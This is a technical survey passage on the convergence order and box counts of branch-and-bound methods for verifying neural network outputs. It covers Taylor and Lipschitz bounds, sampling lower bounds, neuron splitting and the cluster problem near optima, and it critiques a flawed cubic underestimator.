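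A function from Neumaier's review isolates the effect, although he uses it against the linear dominated bounder. Let f(x) = −x₁² − … − xₙ² on the box [0.1h, 1.1h]ⁿ. The Hessian is constant, so L₂ = 0 and the Taylor expansion is exact. The true maximum is −0.01nh², while U₂ is 0.24nh². The entire error of 0.25nh² comes from maximising the terms separately.

U₂ still improves on U₁. The overshoot of U₁ has the same form as that of U₂, with L₁ in place of μ. Near a peak, the Hessian has no positive eigenvalues and μ is zero, so the quadratic part of the overshoot is at most half as large for U₂ as for U₁. The difference is much greater if the bound on L₁ is loose.

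The table gives the overshoots for the running example, with L₀ = 0.66, L₁ = 1.454 and L₂ = 8/3. The bound in the last row uses the same Taylor model as U₂ but maximises all terms together.

| Upper bound | Overshoot on [0, 0.2] | Overshoot on [0, 0.1] |
|---|---|---|
| U₀ | 0.059 | 0.031 |
| U₁ | 0.0144 | 0.0036 |
| U₂ | 0.0076 | 0.0019 |
| Terms of U₂ maximised together | 0.00054 | 0.00006 |

Halving the box divides the overshoot of U₁ and U₂ by about four, and the overshoot in the last row by almost nine. On these two boxes, U₂ is slightly worse than the midpoint tangents of the previous section, which overshoot by 0.0072 and 0.0018 without using second derivatives.

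On a box centred at a peak, G and μ are both zero, so U₂ overshoots only by the cubic term. In the running example, U₂ can prove f < 0.93 on a centred box 0.47 wide. But convergence order concerns every box in the region, and repeated halving rarely puts a peak at the centre of one.

### A cubic underestimator

Kumar and Bajaj (2026), in *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization*, start from the same Taylor expansion. They minimise, so they subtract the cubic term:

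m(x) = f(c) + ∇f(c)ᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ − (Θ/6)‖δ‖³, with Θ ≥ L₂.

For a box with diagonal ω, the gap between f and m is at most (L₂ + Θ)ω³/48. For a fixed Θ, this proves both pointwise and Hausdorff convergence of order three.

Since m is not convex, Kumar and Bajaj need another way to minimise it. They try to make it concave along every coordinate axis (edge-concave), so that its minimum over a box is at a corner and can be found with 2^n evaluations. To do this, their algorithm sets Θ to the larger of L₂ and 3a/(5ω), where a is the largest of the second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ² at the centre.

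If a is positive, 3a/(5ω) grows without limit as the box shrinks and eventually exceeds L₂. From then on,

(L₂ + Θ)ω³/48 = L₂ω³/48 + aω²/80.

The second term is quadratic, so the guarantee drops to order two. The actual order drops too, because at the corners of the box m lies below f by at least aω²/80 − L₂ω³/48. In the theorem on order three, Θ is a constant, but the algorithm uses a value that depends on the box.

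The rule for Θ also has a more serious fault. The second derivative of ‖δ‖³ is zero at δ = 0, so the cubic term adds no concavity at the centre of the box. If a is positive, m curves upwards there along some axis, and no finite Θ can make it edge-concave. The minimum of m may then lie inside the box and be lower than its value at every corner, so the smallest corner value is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on f. The published proof is wrong because it replaces a quantity that must be large enough with an upper bound on that quantity.

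In the running example, with the signs reversed for maximisation, the rule gives Θ = 4.36 on [−0.1, 0.1], and the corner values give an "upper bound" of 0.918. The true maximum is 0.924, so a verifier using this rule would wrongly certify that f < 0.92. Kumar and Bajaj's optimiser also runs a local search on every box, which may still find the correct minimum, but the bound does not prove that it is the minimum.

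Every small enough box around a typical interior minimum has this problem, because the second derivatives there are positive. The corner method is valid when no ∂²f/∂xᵢ² is positive at the centre. Then Θ = L₂ suffices, and the bound has order three but requires 2^n evaluations per box. The largest benchmark problems in the paper have 20 variables, so they require about a million evaluations per box.

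### What order three costs per box

A Taylor-based bound reaches order three if it maximizes the quadratic part exactly and bounds the cubic remainder separately. The quadratic expansion differs from f by at most L₂ρ³/6, so the quadratic's maximum plus L₂ρ³/6 exceeds the true maximum by at most L₂ρ³/3. On a cube of width w, this is L₂·n^(3/2)·w³/24. The computation required depends on the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues and on how close the box is to a stationary point.

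Many boxes away from stationary points need no quadratic model. If |∂f/∂xᵢ(c)| exceeds L₁ρ for every variable, f is monotone in each of them throughout the box. Its maximum is then at a known corner, where evaluating the network gives the exact value. HiTAB already computes everything this test requires. If only some variables pass, the verifier can fix each of those at the end of its range that maximizes f and continue with the remaining variables.

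Near a typical interior peak, the Hessian at the centre of the box is negative definite, so maximising the quadratic expansion is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle in time polynomial in n. Makino and Berz's quadratic fast bounder uses the same property with less computation. If the Hessian has positive eigenvalues, the exact method may need to solve up to 3^n linear systems. A verifier can instead use U₂ on such boxes, with convergence of order two. Such boxes do not occur close to a peak with a negative definite Hessian, where small boxes are most needed.

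The verifier must also compute the Hessian at every centre, which takes roughly as much work as n gradients. This is manageable for six inputs, but for 784 pixels the matrix has over 600,000 entries. Entesari and Fazlyab form the full matrix in their experiments and suggest iterative eigenvalue methods for larger networks. These methods approach the largest eigenvalue from below, so a sound bound would need a safety margin.

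Entesari and Fazlyab report that tighter ways of maximising their Taylor model brought only modest gains for the extra computation. In the running example, maximising the terms together cuts the overshoot on [0, 0.2] by a factor of 14, but that calculation uses an almost exact L₂. If the bound on L₂ were 100 times too large, the cubic term alone would be 0.044 on this box, about six times the error from maximising the terms separately. A loose bound on L₂ could therefore explain their result, and if it does, that bound would have to be tightened before better maximisation could help much.

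## How many boxes are needed in the worst case

Suppose a bounding method overshoots the true maximum by at most τ·w^β on every box of width w. A verifier can then divide the original box into equal cubes small enough that τ·w^β is at most ε, and bound the network on each cube. The number of cubes depends on τ, β, ε and the number of inputs. This count holds wherever the maximum lies, because it assumes the verifier never discards a box early. A search that discards boxes usually needs far fewer.

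### Dividing the box evenly

The error is at most ε if w is at most (ε/τ)^(1/β). If the original box is a cube with sides of length W, the verifier has to cut each of its n sides into at least W/w pieces. The number of boxes is therefore

⌈W · (τ/ε)^(1/β)⌉^n,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The highest of the resulting bounds is at most ε above the true maximum. This proves f < c whenever the true maximum is more than ε below c.

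The Lipschitz bound adds L times the largest distance from the centre to the value at the centre. Suppose distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, which is called the max-norm. No point of a cube is then more than w/2 from the centre, so τ = L/2, β = 1 and the count is

⌈WL/(2ε)⌉^n.

Here L bounds the change in f per unit of max-norm distance. For a smooth function, it is the largest sum of the absolute partial derivatives at any point.

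*ReachLipBnB* uses Euclidean distance instead, so the corners are √n·w/2 from the centre. If L₀ is the Euclidean constant, the count becomes ⌈√n·WL₀/(2ε)⌉^n. The two counts agree if all partial derivatives have the same size. If f depends on only one input, L₀ equals L and the Euclidean count is larger by a factor of n^(n/2), which is 216 for six inputs.

In the running example, f(x) = tanh(x + 0.5) − tanh(x − 0.5), proving f < 0.93 requires an error below 0.0058. On [−2, 2], with L = 0.66, the Lipschitz bound needs 229 boxes. Midpoint tangents have order two and a prefactor of about 0.19, so they need 24. (The prefactor of 0.19 is valid only if neither neuron has its inflection point inside a box. The inflection points are at ±0.5, which are edges of the 24 boxes.)

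The table shows how the number of boxes, before rounding, depends on the convergence order and the number of inputs when W = τ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| Order β | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^20 |
| 2 | 100 | 10^5 | 10^10 |
| 3 | 22 | 2,150 | 4.6 million |

At order three, each side needs 4.64 pieces. Rounding up to 5 gives 25, 3,125 and 9.8 million boxes.

The number of boxes scales with the tolerance ε as (1/ε)^(n/β), where n is the number of inputs and β is the convergence order, so it grows at the same rate for ten inputs at order two as for five inputs at order one. With ten inputs, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of boxes by 1,024 at order one, 32 at order two and about 10 at order three.

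The worst-case number of boxes scales with the prefactor raised to the same exponent. With ten inputs, the fourfold difference in prefactor between endpoint and midpoint tangents can mean 4^5 = 1,024 times as many boxes.

### Order against prefactor

Compare a method of order one with prefactor τ₁ and a method of order two with prefactor τ₂. The second-order method can use wider boxes if (τ₂/ε)^(1/2) < τ₁/ε, or equivalently

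τ₂ < τ₁²/ε.

The number of inputs affects how many boxes the better method saves, but not which method is better, because it does not appear in this condition. With τ₁ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a second-order method needs fewer boxes if its prefactor is below 100.

Both prefactors grow with the depth of the network, but the growth in their guaranteed values nearly cancels when the two kinds of bounds are compared. For a tanh network with six hidden layers and weight norms of 3, the layer-by-layer calculation gives a prefactor of 2,187 for interval bounds and about 920,000 for linear bounds. The linear bounds therefore have the better guarantee at every tolerance below about 5.2, and the network's output range is at most 6 wide. This guarantee may still be useless in practice, because with six inputs, W = 1 and ε = 0.01, it only limits the number of boxes to about 8 × 10^23.

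### Published guarantees

Entesari and colleagues prove that *ReachLipBnB* always finishes, but they do not state how many boxes it may need. The Euclidean count above follows from their proof, but it needs two adjustments because the search halves boxes instead of cutting them into equal pieces at the start. The number of pieces on each side becomes a power of two, which can multiply the count by almost 2^n. The search also bounds the larger boxes along the way, but this adds little because a search that ends with M boxes has bounded 2M − 1 in total.

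A general theorem comes from Schöbel and Scholz (2009), in *The theoretical and empirical rate of convergence for geometric branch-and-bound methods*, who study problems such as choosing the best location for a facility. Their algorithm halves every side of a box at once, which gives 2^n smaller boxes. If the gap is at most C times the diagonal to the power p, and the original box has diagonal D, the algorithm needs at most

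1 + 2^n + 2^(2n) + … + 2^(zn) iterations, with z = ⌈log₂(D · (C/ε)^(1/p))⌉.

For D = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, they calculate 1,398,101 iterations for two inputs at order one, 1,365 at order two and 341 at order three. For three inputs, the numbers are about 1.2 billion, 37,449 and 4,681. These totals actually count every box that the algorithm bounds. The algorithm never has to split the smallest boxes, so the two-input case at order two, with 1,365 boxes, takes only 341 iterations.

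Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, call this bound very conservative and count the boxes around a minimum instead. Schöbel and Scholz themselves calculate that if the algorithm can discard half of the boxes at every level, the three-input numbers fall to exactly the two-input ones. In any dimension n, discarding half of the boxes at each level saves as much as removing one input, because half of 2^n is 2^(n−1).

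Their definition of order also includes the point at which the algorithm evaluates the function. A straight line on an interval has its minimum at one end, so the gap is zero if the algorithm evaluates the line there, but proportional to the interval's width if it evaluates the centre, even though the bound is exact. The same can happen in a verifier that compares a second-order bound with values at box centres. When the maximum is at a corner of the original box, the best centre value is below it by an amount proportional to w, so closing the gap to ε can take as many boxes as with a first-order method. Comparing the bound with a threshold c avoids this problem because the proof does not depend on the best value found.

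Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami solve this problem in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) and give box counts for both Lipschitz and curvature bounds. They train a network to be a Lyapunov function, which proves that a controlled system is stable because it is positive away from the resting state and decreases as the system moves. Verifying the network means showing that certain functions are never negative on a box.

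For each box they compute two bounds on the minimum. The lower one is HiTAB's bound U₁ with the signs reversed. If G is again the most that the linear part of the expansion can change the value at the centre c, the minimum lies between

f(c) − G − ½L₁ρ² and f(c) − G + ½L₁ρ².

The larger number is valid because it is an upper bound on f at the corner towards which f decreases fastest, according to its gradient. G is the same in both numbers, so the gap between them is L₁ρ², which is second order in ρ wherever the minimum lies.

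On a cube with sides of length 1, their theorems give worst-case counts of the order of

(√n·L₀/ε)^n with the Lipschitz constant and (n·L₁/ε)^(n/2) with the curvature bound.

Each is 2^n times the count for even division. The factor accounts for boxes whose longest side is twice their shortest, which arise when the search halves one side at a time.

The ratio of the Lipschitz count to the curvature count is (L₀²/(εL₁))^(n/2). For a tanh network with four inputs, one hidden layer and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the paper's curvature formula gives L₁ of about 2.2. At ε = 0.001, the Lipschitz count is then 1.6 × 10^13 and the curvature count is about 7.6 × 10^7. By the paper's estimate, computing the gradient takes about n times as much work as computing the value. With four inputs, using curvature therefore takes about four times the work per box but reduces the number of boxes by a factor of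 about 200,000.

These constants stay moderate because Wei and colleagues build each hidden layer so that it cannot stretch distances. Their curvature bound then grows only in proportion to the number of hidden layers. Going from one hidden layer to four multiplies the bound by 4 and the number of boxes for a four-input network by 16.

They also use a pair of bounds with second derivatives, but they don't give the number of boxes these bounds need. The gap between the bounds contains a quadratic term built from the absolute values of the Hessian's entries, so their convergence order is also two in general.

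The counts depend on the constants only through L₀/ε and L₁/ε. Wei and colleagues point out that scaling down a Lyapunov function reduces its Lipschitz constant and seems to speed up verification at a fixed tolerance. But it also shrinks the function's values by the same factor, so the same tolerance gives a less precise result.

### Limits for methods that only sample

A method that uses only a Lipschitz constant and function values at chosen points cannot avoid the exponent n by placing the boxes more cleverly. Nesterov (2012) proves in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* that any such method needs at least (L/(2ε))^n evaluations on the unit cube, where L is the Lipschitz constant in the max-norm. Dividing the cube evenly takes the same number of boxes, apart from rounding.

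The proof constructs a bad function while the method runs. In terms of maximisation, it goes as follows.

1. Divide the cube into p^n equal smaller cubes, each of width 1/p.
2. Whenever the method evaluates the function, answer zero.
3. If the method stops after fewer than p^n evaluations, at least one small cube contains none of its points.
4. A function that is zero everywhere except for a peak of height L/(2p) at the centre of that cube agrees with all the answers and has Lipschitz constant L.

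The method cannot distinguish this function from the zero function, so it can miss a peak of height L/(2p). To guarantee an error of at most ε, it must rule out such peaks for every p below L/(2ε).

The worst-case number of samples can depend on a dimension smaller than the number of inputs. *A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science* (2019) replaces the constant L with a matrix, which can describe a function that is steep in some directions and flat in others. The worst-case number of samples is then the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the domain after multiplication by this matrix. If a function of ten inputs changes only along two directions, the image of the domain is two-dimensional, and the number of samples grows like (1/ε)² instead of (1/ε)^10, but only for a method that has the matrix.

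Smoothness reduces the exponent but does not remove it. *Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration* (2023) reports a classical result of Bakhvalov on estimating the integral of a function over the n-dimensional unit cube. If all partial derivatives up to order k are at most 1, the best possible error with m function values shrinks like m^(−k/n). The constants in this result depend on n and can tend to zero as n grows, so it does not determine how many values are needed for a fixed tolerance ε and many inputs. A recent improvement shows that the number needed is of the order of (c·n/ε)^(n/k), where c depends only on k.

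*Product rules are optimal for numerical integration in classical smoothness spaces* (2016) shows that lower bounds for integration also apply to approximating a function everywhere, and that half of the approximation error is a lower bound on the error in finding its maximum. The half arises because a function can be zero at every sampled point but reach a height e elsewhere. Its maximum is then at least e, while the zero function has the same samples and a maximum of zero. Both functions therefore get the same estimate, which is wrong by at least e/2 for one of them.

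The exponent n/k is the same as in the even-division count for a method of order β = k. So if only a curvature bound is known, no method of this kind can improve on the exponent n/2, which a second-order bound reaches. Evaluating derivatives as well does not change the exponent, because all derivatives of a smooth hidden peak can be zero at every sampled point.

### What reading the weights changes

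These limits apply to verifiers, such as *ReachLipBnB*, that use the weights only to calculate L and otherwise evaluate the network at points. If a network's output is exactly zero but the calculated L is large, *ReachLipBnB* has to divide the box until L₀ times the half-diagonal is below the threshold, because nothing else rules out a peak between the evaluated points.

A bound derived from the weights covers every input in a box at once. The weights also determine where any peaks are, so function values could not be made up as the method runs, as they are in Nesterov's proof. For example, a single tanh neuron with 100 inputs reaches its maximum at the corner of the box determined by the signs of its weights. One evaluation at that corner is enough, whereas the sampling bound would be (L/(2ε))^100 evaluations.

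A narrow peak in many dimensions can also be easy to locate. Consider the sum f(s(x₁ − a₁)) + … + f(s(xₙ − aₙ)), where f is the running example and s is a large number. This sum uses 2n tanh neurons, and feeding it into one more steep tanh neuron leaves a single narrow peak around the point (a₁, …, aₙ). A sampling method may have to search the whole cube for this peak. A program that reads the weights can instead maximise the terms one by one, because each term depends on one input and the last neuron is increasing. The total work is then the sum of the work for n one-dimensional searches, rather than the product.

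Most networks do not separate in this way, and results on computational hardness make a method that is fast for all of them unlikely. Nesterov gives an example in which the whole formula is available. Given n stones with whole-number weights a₁, …, aₙ, can they be divided into two piles of equal weight? This problem is NP-hard. It has the answer yes exactly when the minimum of

Σᵢ xᵢ⁴ − (1/n)(Σᵢ xᵢ²)² + (Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ)⁴ + (1 − x₁)⁴

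is zero. The first two terms together are never negative, and they are zero only if all xᵢ have the same absolute value. The last term then forces x₁ = 1, so every other xᵢ is 1 or −1 and assigns a stone to a pile. The third term is zero only if the piles balance. Minimising even a polynomial of degree four is therefore NP-hard.

For tanh and sigmoid networks, Bournez and colleagues proved NP-hardness even with a tolerance. This means that no algorithm runs in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. The result doesn't give a number of boxes for any particular network, whereas the sampling bounds give a definite number of evaluations and need no unproved assumption.

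Worst-case hardness does not imply that every small controller is hard to verify. With a fixed number of inputs, the number of boxes needed under even division is polynomial in L/ε. The hard cases must therefore have many inputs or a ratio L/ε that grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size, as it can in deep networks.

### Splitting neurons

If a verifier divides the pre-activation interval of each of N neurons into k pieces, there are k^N combinations of pieces. Many of these can be empty, because no input puts every neuron in its chosen piece at once.

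In a network with one hidden layer, we can bound the number of non-empty combinations. Suppose the network has two inputs and ten neurons, with four pieces for each neuron. Every pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each cut is a straight line in the input plane. Each neuron contributes three parallel lines, for a total of 30.

If we draw the lines one at a time, each new line adds one region, plus at most one more for every earlier line it crosses. Lines of the same neuron never cross, and each of the 45 pairs of neurons gives at most nine crossings. So there are at most 1 + 30 + 405 = 436 regions, compared with 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations.

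With n inputs, the same reasoning gives at most

Σ C(N, i)·(k − 1)^i, summed over i from 0 to n,

non-empty combinations, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of N. For the first layer of the quadrotor controller, with six inputs and 32 neurons cut once each, this is about 1.15 million out of 4.3 billion. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals k^N and excludes nothing.

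If T is the width of the widest pre-activation interval, the error of the usual linear bounds is at most a constant times (T/k)², so k has to grow like (1/ε)^(1/2) as the tolerance ε shrinks. The number of non-empty combinations grows like (1/ε)^(n/2), with the same exponent as input splitting at order two, while the total number of combinations grows like (1/ε)^(N/2). With two inputs and ten neurons, reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 multiplies the number of non-empty combinations by about 100 and the total number by about 10^10.

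Input splitting reaches the same accuracy with fewer pieces than neuron splitting when there are few inputs. Cutting every side of the input box into k pieces also divides the width of every first-layer pre-activation interval by k, and it takes only k^n boxes for n inputs. In the example, that is 16 boxes instead of up to 436 regions. For one hidden layer, splitting every neuron evenly therefore has the better guarantee only if the network has fewer neurons than inputs. Practical verifiers do not split evenly, and neuron splitting can do much better if only a few neurons cause most of the error.

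In deeper layers, the cuts are curved surfaces in the space of inputs. Two of them can cross more than once, so the formula no longer bounds the number of regions.

### Detecting empty combinations

The smaller count requires the verifier to detect and discard empty combinations. It must also maximise its linear bounds over the region each combination describes, rather than over the whole input box.

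GenBaB, the verifier of Shi and colleagues, handles both with Lagrange multipliers. It chooses which neuron to split next by estimating how much each possible split would improve the bound. It reuses earlier linear bounds for these estimates to avoid a full propagation through the network for every candidate. Since GenBaB splits one neuron at a time, it never lists all k^N combinations, and proving a subproblem eliminates all the subproblems that splitting it further would have produced.

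Suppose a branch requires a neuron's pre-activation z to be at most s. On this branch s − z is never negative, so adding m·(s − z) to an upper bound keeps it valid for any multiplier m ≥ 0. If the branch is empty and the linear bounds are tight enough to show that s − z is negative on the whole input box, increasing m lowers the upper bound without limit. The bound eventually falls below the threshold, and GenBaB discards the branch without a separate test for emptiness. This may take many optimisation steps.

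*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) translates every split into a linear constraint on the input. The constraint is exact for a first-layer neuron. For a deeper neuron, the verifier has a linear upper bound U(x) on z(x), so a branch with z ≥ s can contain an input x only if U(x) ≥ s.

Write such a constraint as g·x + h ≤ 0. On a box with centre c and half-sides rᵢ, the smallest possible value of the left-hand side is

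g·c + h − Σᵢ |gᵢ|·rᵢ.

If this number is positive, no input in the box satisfies the constraint, so the branch is empty. The test takes a number of operations proportional to n and works for any activation function. It can miss empty branches for deeper neurons, because U may be well above z.

Several constraints can contradict each other even if each one can be satisfied alone. On the square from −1 to 1 in both inputs, take

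x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ ≤ −0.2.

Adding the first two gives x₁ ≥ 0.5, so no input satisfies all three. A linear program would always detect this, but Zhou and colleagues found that a standard solver was hundreds of times slower than their own methods.

Relaxed clipping, which takes the least computation of their methods, shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all the inputs a constraint allows. Applied to each of the three constraints separately, it leaves the box with x₁ between −0.5 and −0.2 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, so it doesn't detect the contradiction. A variant that updates the box after each constraint does detect it, because after the second constraint the box has x₁ ≥ 0, which contradicts the third.

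Complete clipping takes more computation and uses the constraints to tighten the pre-activation intervals directly. With one constraint, the verifier finds the extreme value of a linear function over a box by choosing a single multiplier, which it can do exactly by sorting n ratios. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing verifiers usually compute the pre-activation intervals of the hidden layers once and keep them during neuron splitting. Splitting a first-layer neuron then leaves the intervals of deeper neurons as wide as before, and the error from those neurons does not shrink until the verifier splits them too. Clip-and-Verify narrows the deeper intervals by evaluating stored linear bounds on the clipped region. This takes much less computation than propagating new bounds, but the stored bounds keep the gap they had on the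 original box, so the deeper intervals cannot shrink to zero width unless the verifier computes new linear bounds or splits those neurons as well.

Clipping also helps with input splitting, because a bound too loose to prove the property on a whole box may still prove it on part of the box. In the running example, midpoint tangents on [0, 0.2] give an upper line that starts at 0.9314 and has slope −0.144. This line is below 0.93 for every x above about 0.0098, so the verifier can keep only [0, 0.0098] instead of halving the box. New tangents on that interval complete the proof. On a box centred at the peak, the upper line is horizontal, so clipping removes nothing unless the line already proves the property on the whole box.

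## How many boxes gather near the minimum

An even grid uses equally narrow boxes everywhere, while branch and bound can discard a wide box wherever the function is far from its optimum. Close to the optimum, function values differ so little that only a very tight bound can rule a box out, so small undecided boxes accumulate there. This is known as the cluster problem. Kearfott and Du (1993) analysed it for one input in *The Cluster Problem in Global Optimization*, and Du and Kearfott (1994) analysed it for several in *The cluster problem in multivariate global optimization*. Both papers minimise a function, but their counts also apply to maximising f, which is equivalent to minimising −f.

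One of their examples is (x − 1)² on [0, 2], which has its minimum of 0 at x = 1. They write it as x(x − 2) + 1 and bound it by interval arithmetic, which has order one. If all intervals have width w, the true minimum on the interval from 1 + kw to 1 + (k + 1)w is k²w², but interval arithmetic gives the lower bound k(k + 1)w² − w. The algorithm can discard the interval only if this bound is above zero, so k(k + 1) must exceed 1/w. About 1/√w intervals therefore remain on each side of the minimum.

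Kearfott and Du ran the algorithm until all intervals were narrower than a given limit. It ended with 64 intervals for a limit of 10^−3 and 8,192 for a limit of 10^−7, exactly as this calculation predicts. With a second-order bound, it ended with six intervals at every limit from 10^−2 to 10^−7.

### The count around an interior minimum

Let x* be a minimum inside the region, and let λ₁ > 0 be the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian there, which is the smallest curvature in any direction. Close to x*, f(x) is at least about f(x*) + ½λ₁‖x − x*‖². The points whose values are within ε of the minimum therefore lie in a ball of radius

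r = √(2ε/λ₁).

Suppose that the lower bound on a box of width w is at most K·w^β below the true minimum on that box, and that the search already knows the value f(x*). On a box of width

δ = (ε/K)^(1/β)

the error is at most ε. If such a box lies outside the ball, its true minimum is above f(x*) + ε, so its lower bound is above f(x*) and the search discards it. Boxes that meet the ball may have to shrink all the way to width δ. The ball is 2r across, so their number is roughly

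(2r/δ)^n = (√(8/λ₁) · K^(1/β) · ε^(1/2 − 1/β))^n.

At convergence order one, the number of boxes near the minimum grows like (1/ε)^(n/2), while the number in an even grid grows like (1/ε)^n. With six inputs, reducing ε by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies the number near the minimum by 10^6, compared with 10^12 for the grid. At order two, ε cancels, so the number stays at about (8K/λ₁)^(n/2). At order three, the number falls as ε shrinks, until only the boxes that contain x* are left.

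The total number of boxes still grows slowly at order two, because dividing ε by four adds one round of halving. The same argument applies at every earlier width, so a similar number of boxes remains after each round.

Du and Kearfott derived the count by grouping the boxes into square rings around x*. Every point of the k-th ring is at least kw from x*, so f exceeds its minimum there by at least ½λ₁(kw)². The algorithm discards the whole ring once this excess is larger than the error K·w^β. They tested the result on (x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 1)², where the number of boxes should double each time the width halves if the bound is first-order. The number rose from 119 to 236, 467 and 927, but then only to 1,057. With a second-order bound, it stayed between 11 and 14.

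The required convergence order depends on how fast f grows away from its minimum. If f grows like the p-th power of the distance, the ball has a radius proportional to ε^(1/p), and the number of boxes is independent of ε only if β is at least p. For example, if f grows like x⁴ near its minimum, the relaxation needs order at least four.

A network can also be completely flat in some directions. If it has 784 inputs and 100 neurons in its first layer, an input can move in at least 684 independent directions without changing any of the first layer's weighted sums. An interior minimum is then not a single point, λ₁ is zero, and the local count does not apply.

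### Thresholds for the prefactor

In *Complete search in continuous global optimization and constraint satisfaction*, Neumaier (2004) estimated the number of boxes by dividing the volume of the region near the minimum by the volume of one box. He concluded that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with n even at convergence order two. Wechsung and colleagues point out that the volume of a ball of radius one tends to zero as n grows, so the estimate wrongly implies that the cluster problem disappears in high dimensions. Most of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, where many boxes contain only a small piece of it, so dividing volumes undercounts the boxes.

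They instead count the boxes needed to cover the ball, assuming x* is at the centre of one of them. At order two, the ratio of r to δ depends only on K/λ₁. If δ is at least 2r, the central box contains the whole ball, so one box is enough. This requires K to be at most λ₁/8. If δ is at least √2·r, a point of the ball can lie outside the central box in only one coordinate, so one extra box on each of the 2n faces covers the rest. This requires K to be at most λ₁/4. Continuing in this way gives the following bounds.

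| Prefactor K | Bound on the number of boxes | With n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| at most λ₁/8 | 1 | 1 |
| at most λ₁/4 | 1 + 2n | 21 |
| at most 3λ₁/8 | 1 + 2n² | 201 |
| at most λ₁/2 | 1 + 2n² + 8·C(n, 3) | 1,161 |
| above 9λ₁/4 | exponential in n | about 6.3 million at K = 4λ₁ |

The bound behind the last row is

⌈2√(K/λ₁)⌉^(n−1) · (⌈2√(K/λ₁)⌉ + 2n·⌈(√2 − 1)·√(K/λ₁)⌉).

With n = 10, λ₁ = 1 and K = 4, this is 4^9 · 24 = 6,291,456. So two methods of order two can need very different numbers of boxes, 21 with a prefactor of 1/4 and about 6.3 million with a prefactor of 4.

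By direct count, about 2.8 million boxes of the grid overlap the ball when K = 4, so the bound is a little over twice the actual number. The volume estimate gives only 84,000 boxes for K = 4 and 0.08 of a box for K = 1/4. However, the volume estimate has the advantage of using the curvature in every direction. Wechsung and colleagues use only the smallest curvature, so their bound can be far too high if f is much flatter in one direction than in the others.

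The bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs n when K exceeds 9λ₁/4, but the true number of boxes can grow more slowly. A box offset from the central one in j coordinates is at least √j·δ/2 from x*, so it can meet the ball only if j is at most 8K/λ₁. For a fixed ratio K/λ₁, the number of boxes therefore grows only polynomially once n is large enough. At K = 4λ₁, however, the limit is 32 coordinates, which excludes no boxes in a problem with ten inputs.

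The prefactor also tends to grow with the number of inputs. For αBB relaxations with a fixed α, the guaranteed value of K is αn/4, so guaranteeing a single box requires α to be at most λ₁/(2n). For HiTAB's curvature bound U₁, the guaranteed value is nL₁/4. Because the curvature bound L₁ is never smaller than λ₁, this value is always above 9λ₁/4 when there are ten or more inputs.

Loose constants matter just as much. With six inputs and convergence order two, a prefactor 100 times larger than necessary allows about a million times as many boxes.

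All these counts assume the bound has its worst possible error on every box. Du and Kearfott note that an exact lower bound produces no cluster, whatever its guaranteed order. An αBB relaxation that recomputes α for each box can give an exact bound near a typical interior minimum.

### When the minimum is not at the centre of a box

If x* is not at the centre of its box, Wechsung and colleagues replace δ with twice the distance from x* to the nearest face. If x* is a quarter of the way across the box, this lowers the one-box threshold from λ₁/8 to λ₁/32.

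At a vertex, 2^n boxes meet, and all of them contain the minimum. With ten inputs, at least 1,024 boxes may have to shrink to width δ, however small K is. The ring argument gives a limit of

(2⌊√(2K/λ₁)⌋ + 2)^n

boxes at order two, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. (Du and Kearfott's printed formula has 1 in place of the final 2, which would allow only one box where 2^n meet.) For n = 10 and K = λ₁/4, the limit is 1,024 boxes instead of the 21 for a centred minimum.

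Repeated halving can easily put an optimum at a vertex of a box. In the running example, f(x) = tanh(x + 0.5) − tanh(x − 0.5), the peak is at the centre of [−2, 2], so the first cut goes through it. Back-boxing and epsilon-inflation can avoid this by placing a box around an optimum that a local search has found.

The counts also assume that the search knows f(x*) exactly. Du and Kearfott prove a second theorem for the case where the best known value comes from the box vertex nearest to x*. If λₙ is the largest curvature at the minimum, the number of boxes of width w is at most about

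(2√(2K·w^(β−2)/λ₁ + (n/4)·(λₙ/λ₁)) + 2)^n.

The printed formula is again too low, because it counts the boxes on only one side of x* in each coordinate. The second term under the root does not depend on the bounding method, so many boxes can stay undecided if the best value found so far is poor, even when the lower bounds are exact. A local search usually removes this problem, and it does not arise if the verifier compares its bounds with a fixed threshold.

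### Minima on the edge of the input box

Verification regions are often small enough for the network to be monotone in most inputs, so the minimum lies on the boundary of the box. From a minimum at a corner, f can grow linearly in every direction into the box, whereas at an interior minimum the gradient is zero and f grows only quadratically.

Suppose the minimum is at a corner of the input box and the function rises with positive slope along every edge leaving that corner. Let s be the smallest of these slopes, and measure distance as the sum of the changes in all coordinates. Points whose values are within ε of the minimum then lie within about ε/s of the corner. If a first-order relaxation has error at most K times the box width, the boxes there have to shrink to width ε/K. Both lengths are proportional to ε, so the number of boxes depends on K/s and not on ε, and first-order convergence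 is enough to keep the cluster from growing as the tolerance shrinks.

Kearfott and Du tested this by restricting (x − 1)² to [1.01, 5], which puts the minimum at the left end, where the slope is 0.02. With the first-order bound, K is about 0.99 there, so about 0.99/0.02, or 50, intervals should remain. The observed number levelled off at 51. On [0.101, 5], where the minimum is in the interior, the number reached 7,402 at the smallest limit and was still growing.

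Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, prove a general version for problems with constraints. If f is differentiable at the minimum and has a positive slope in every direction that leads to nearby feasible points, the number of boxes that remain with a first-order bound does not depend on ε. One box is enough if K is at most s/4. They also extend the result to some functions with a kink at the minimum.

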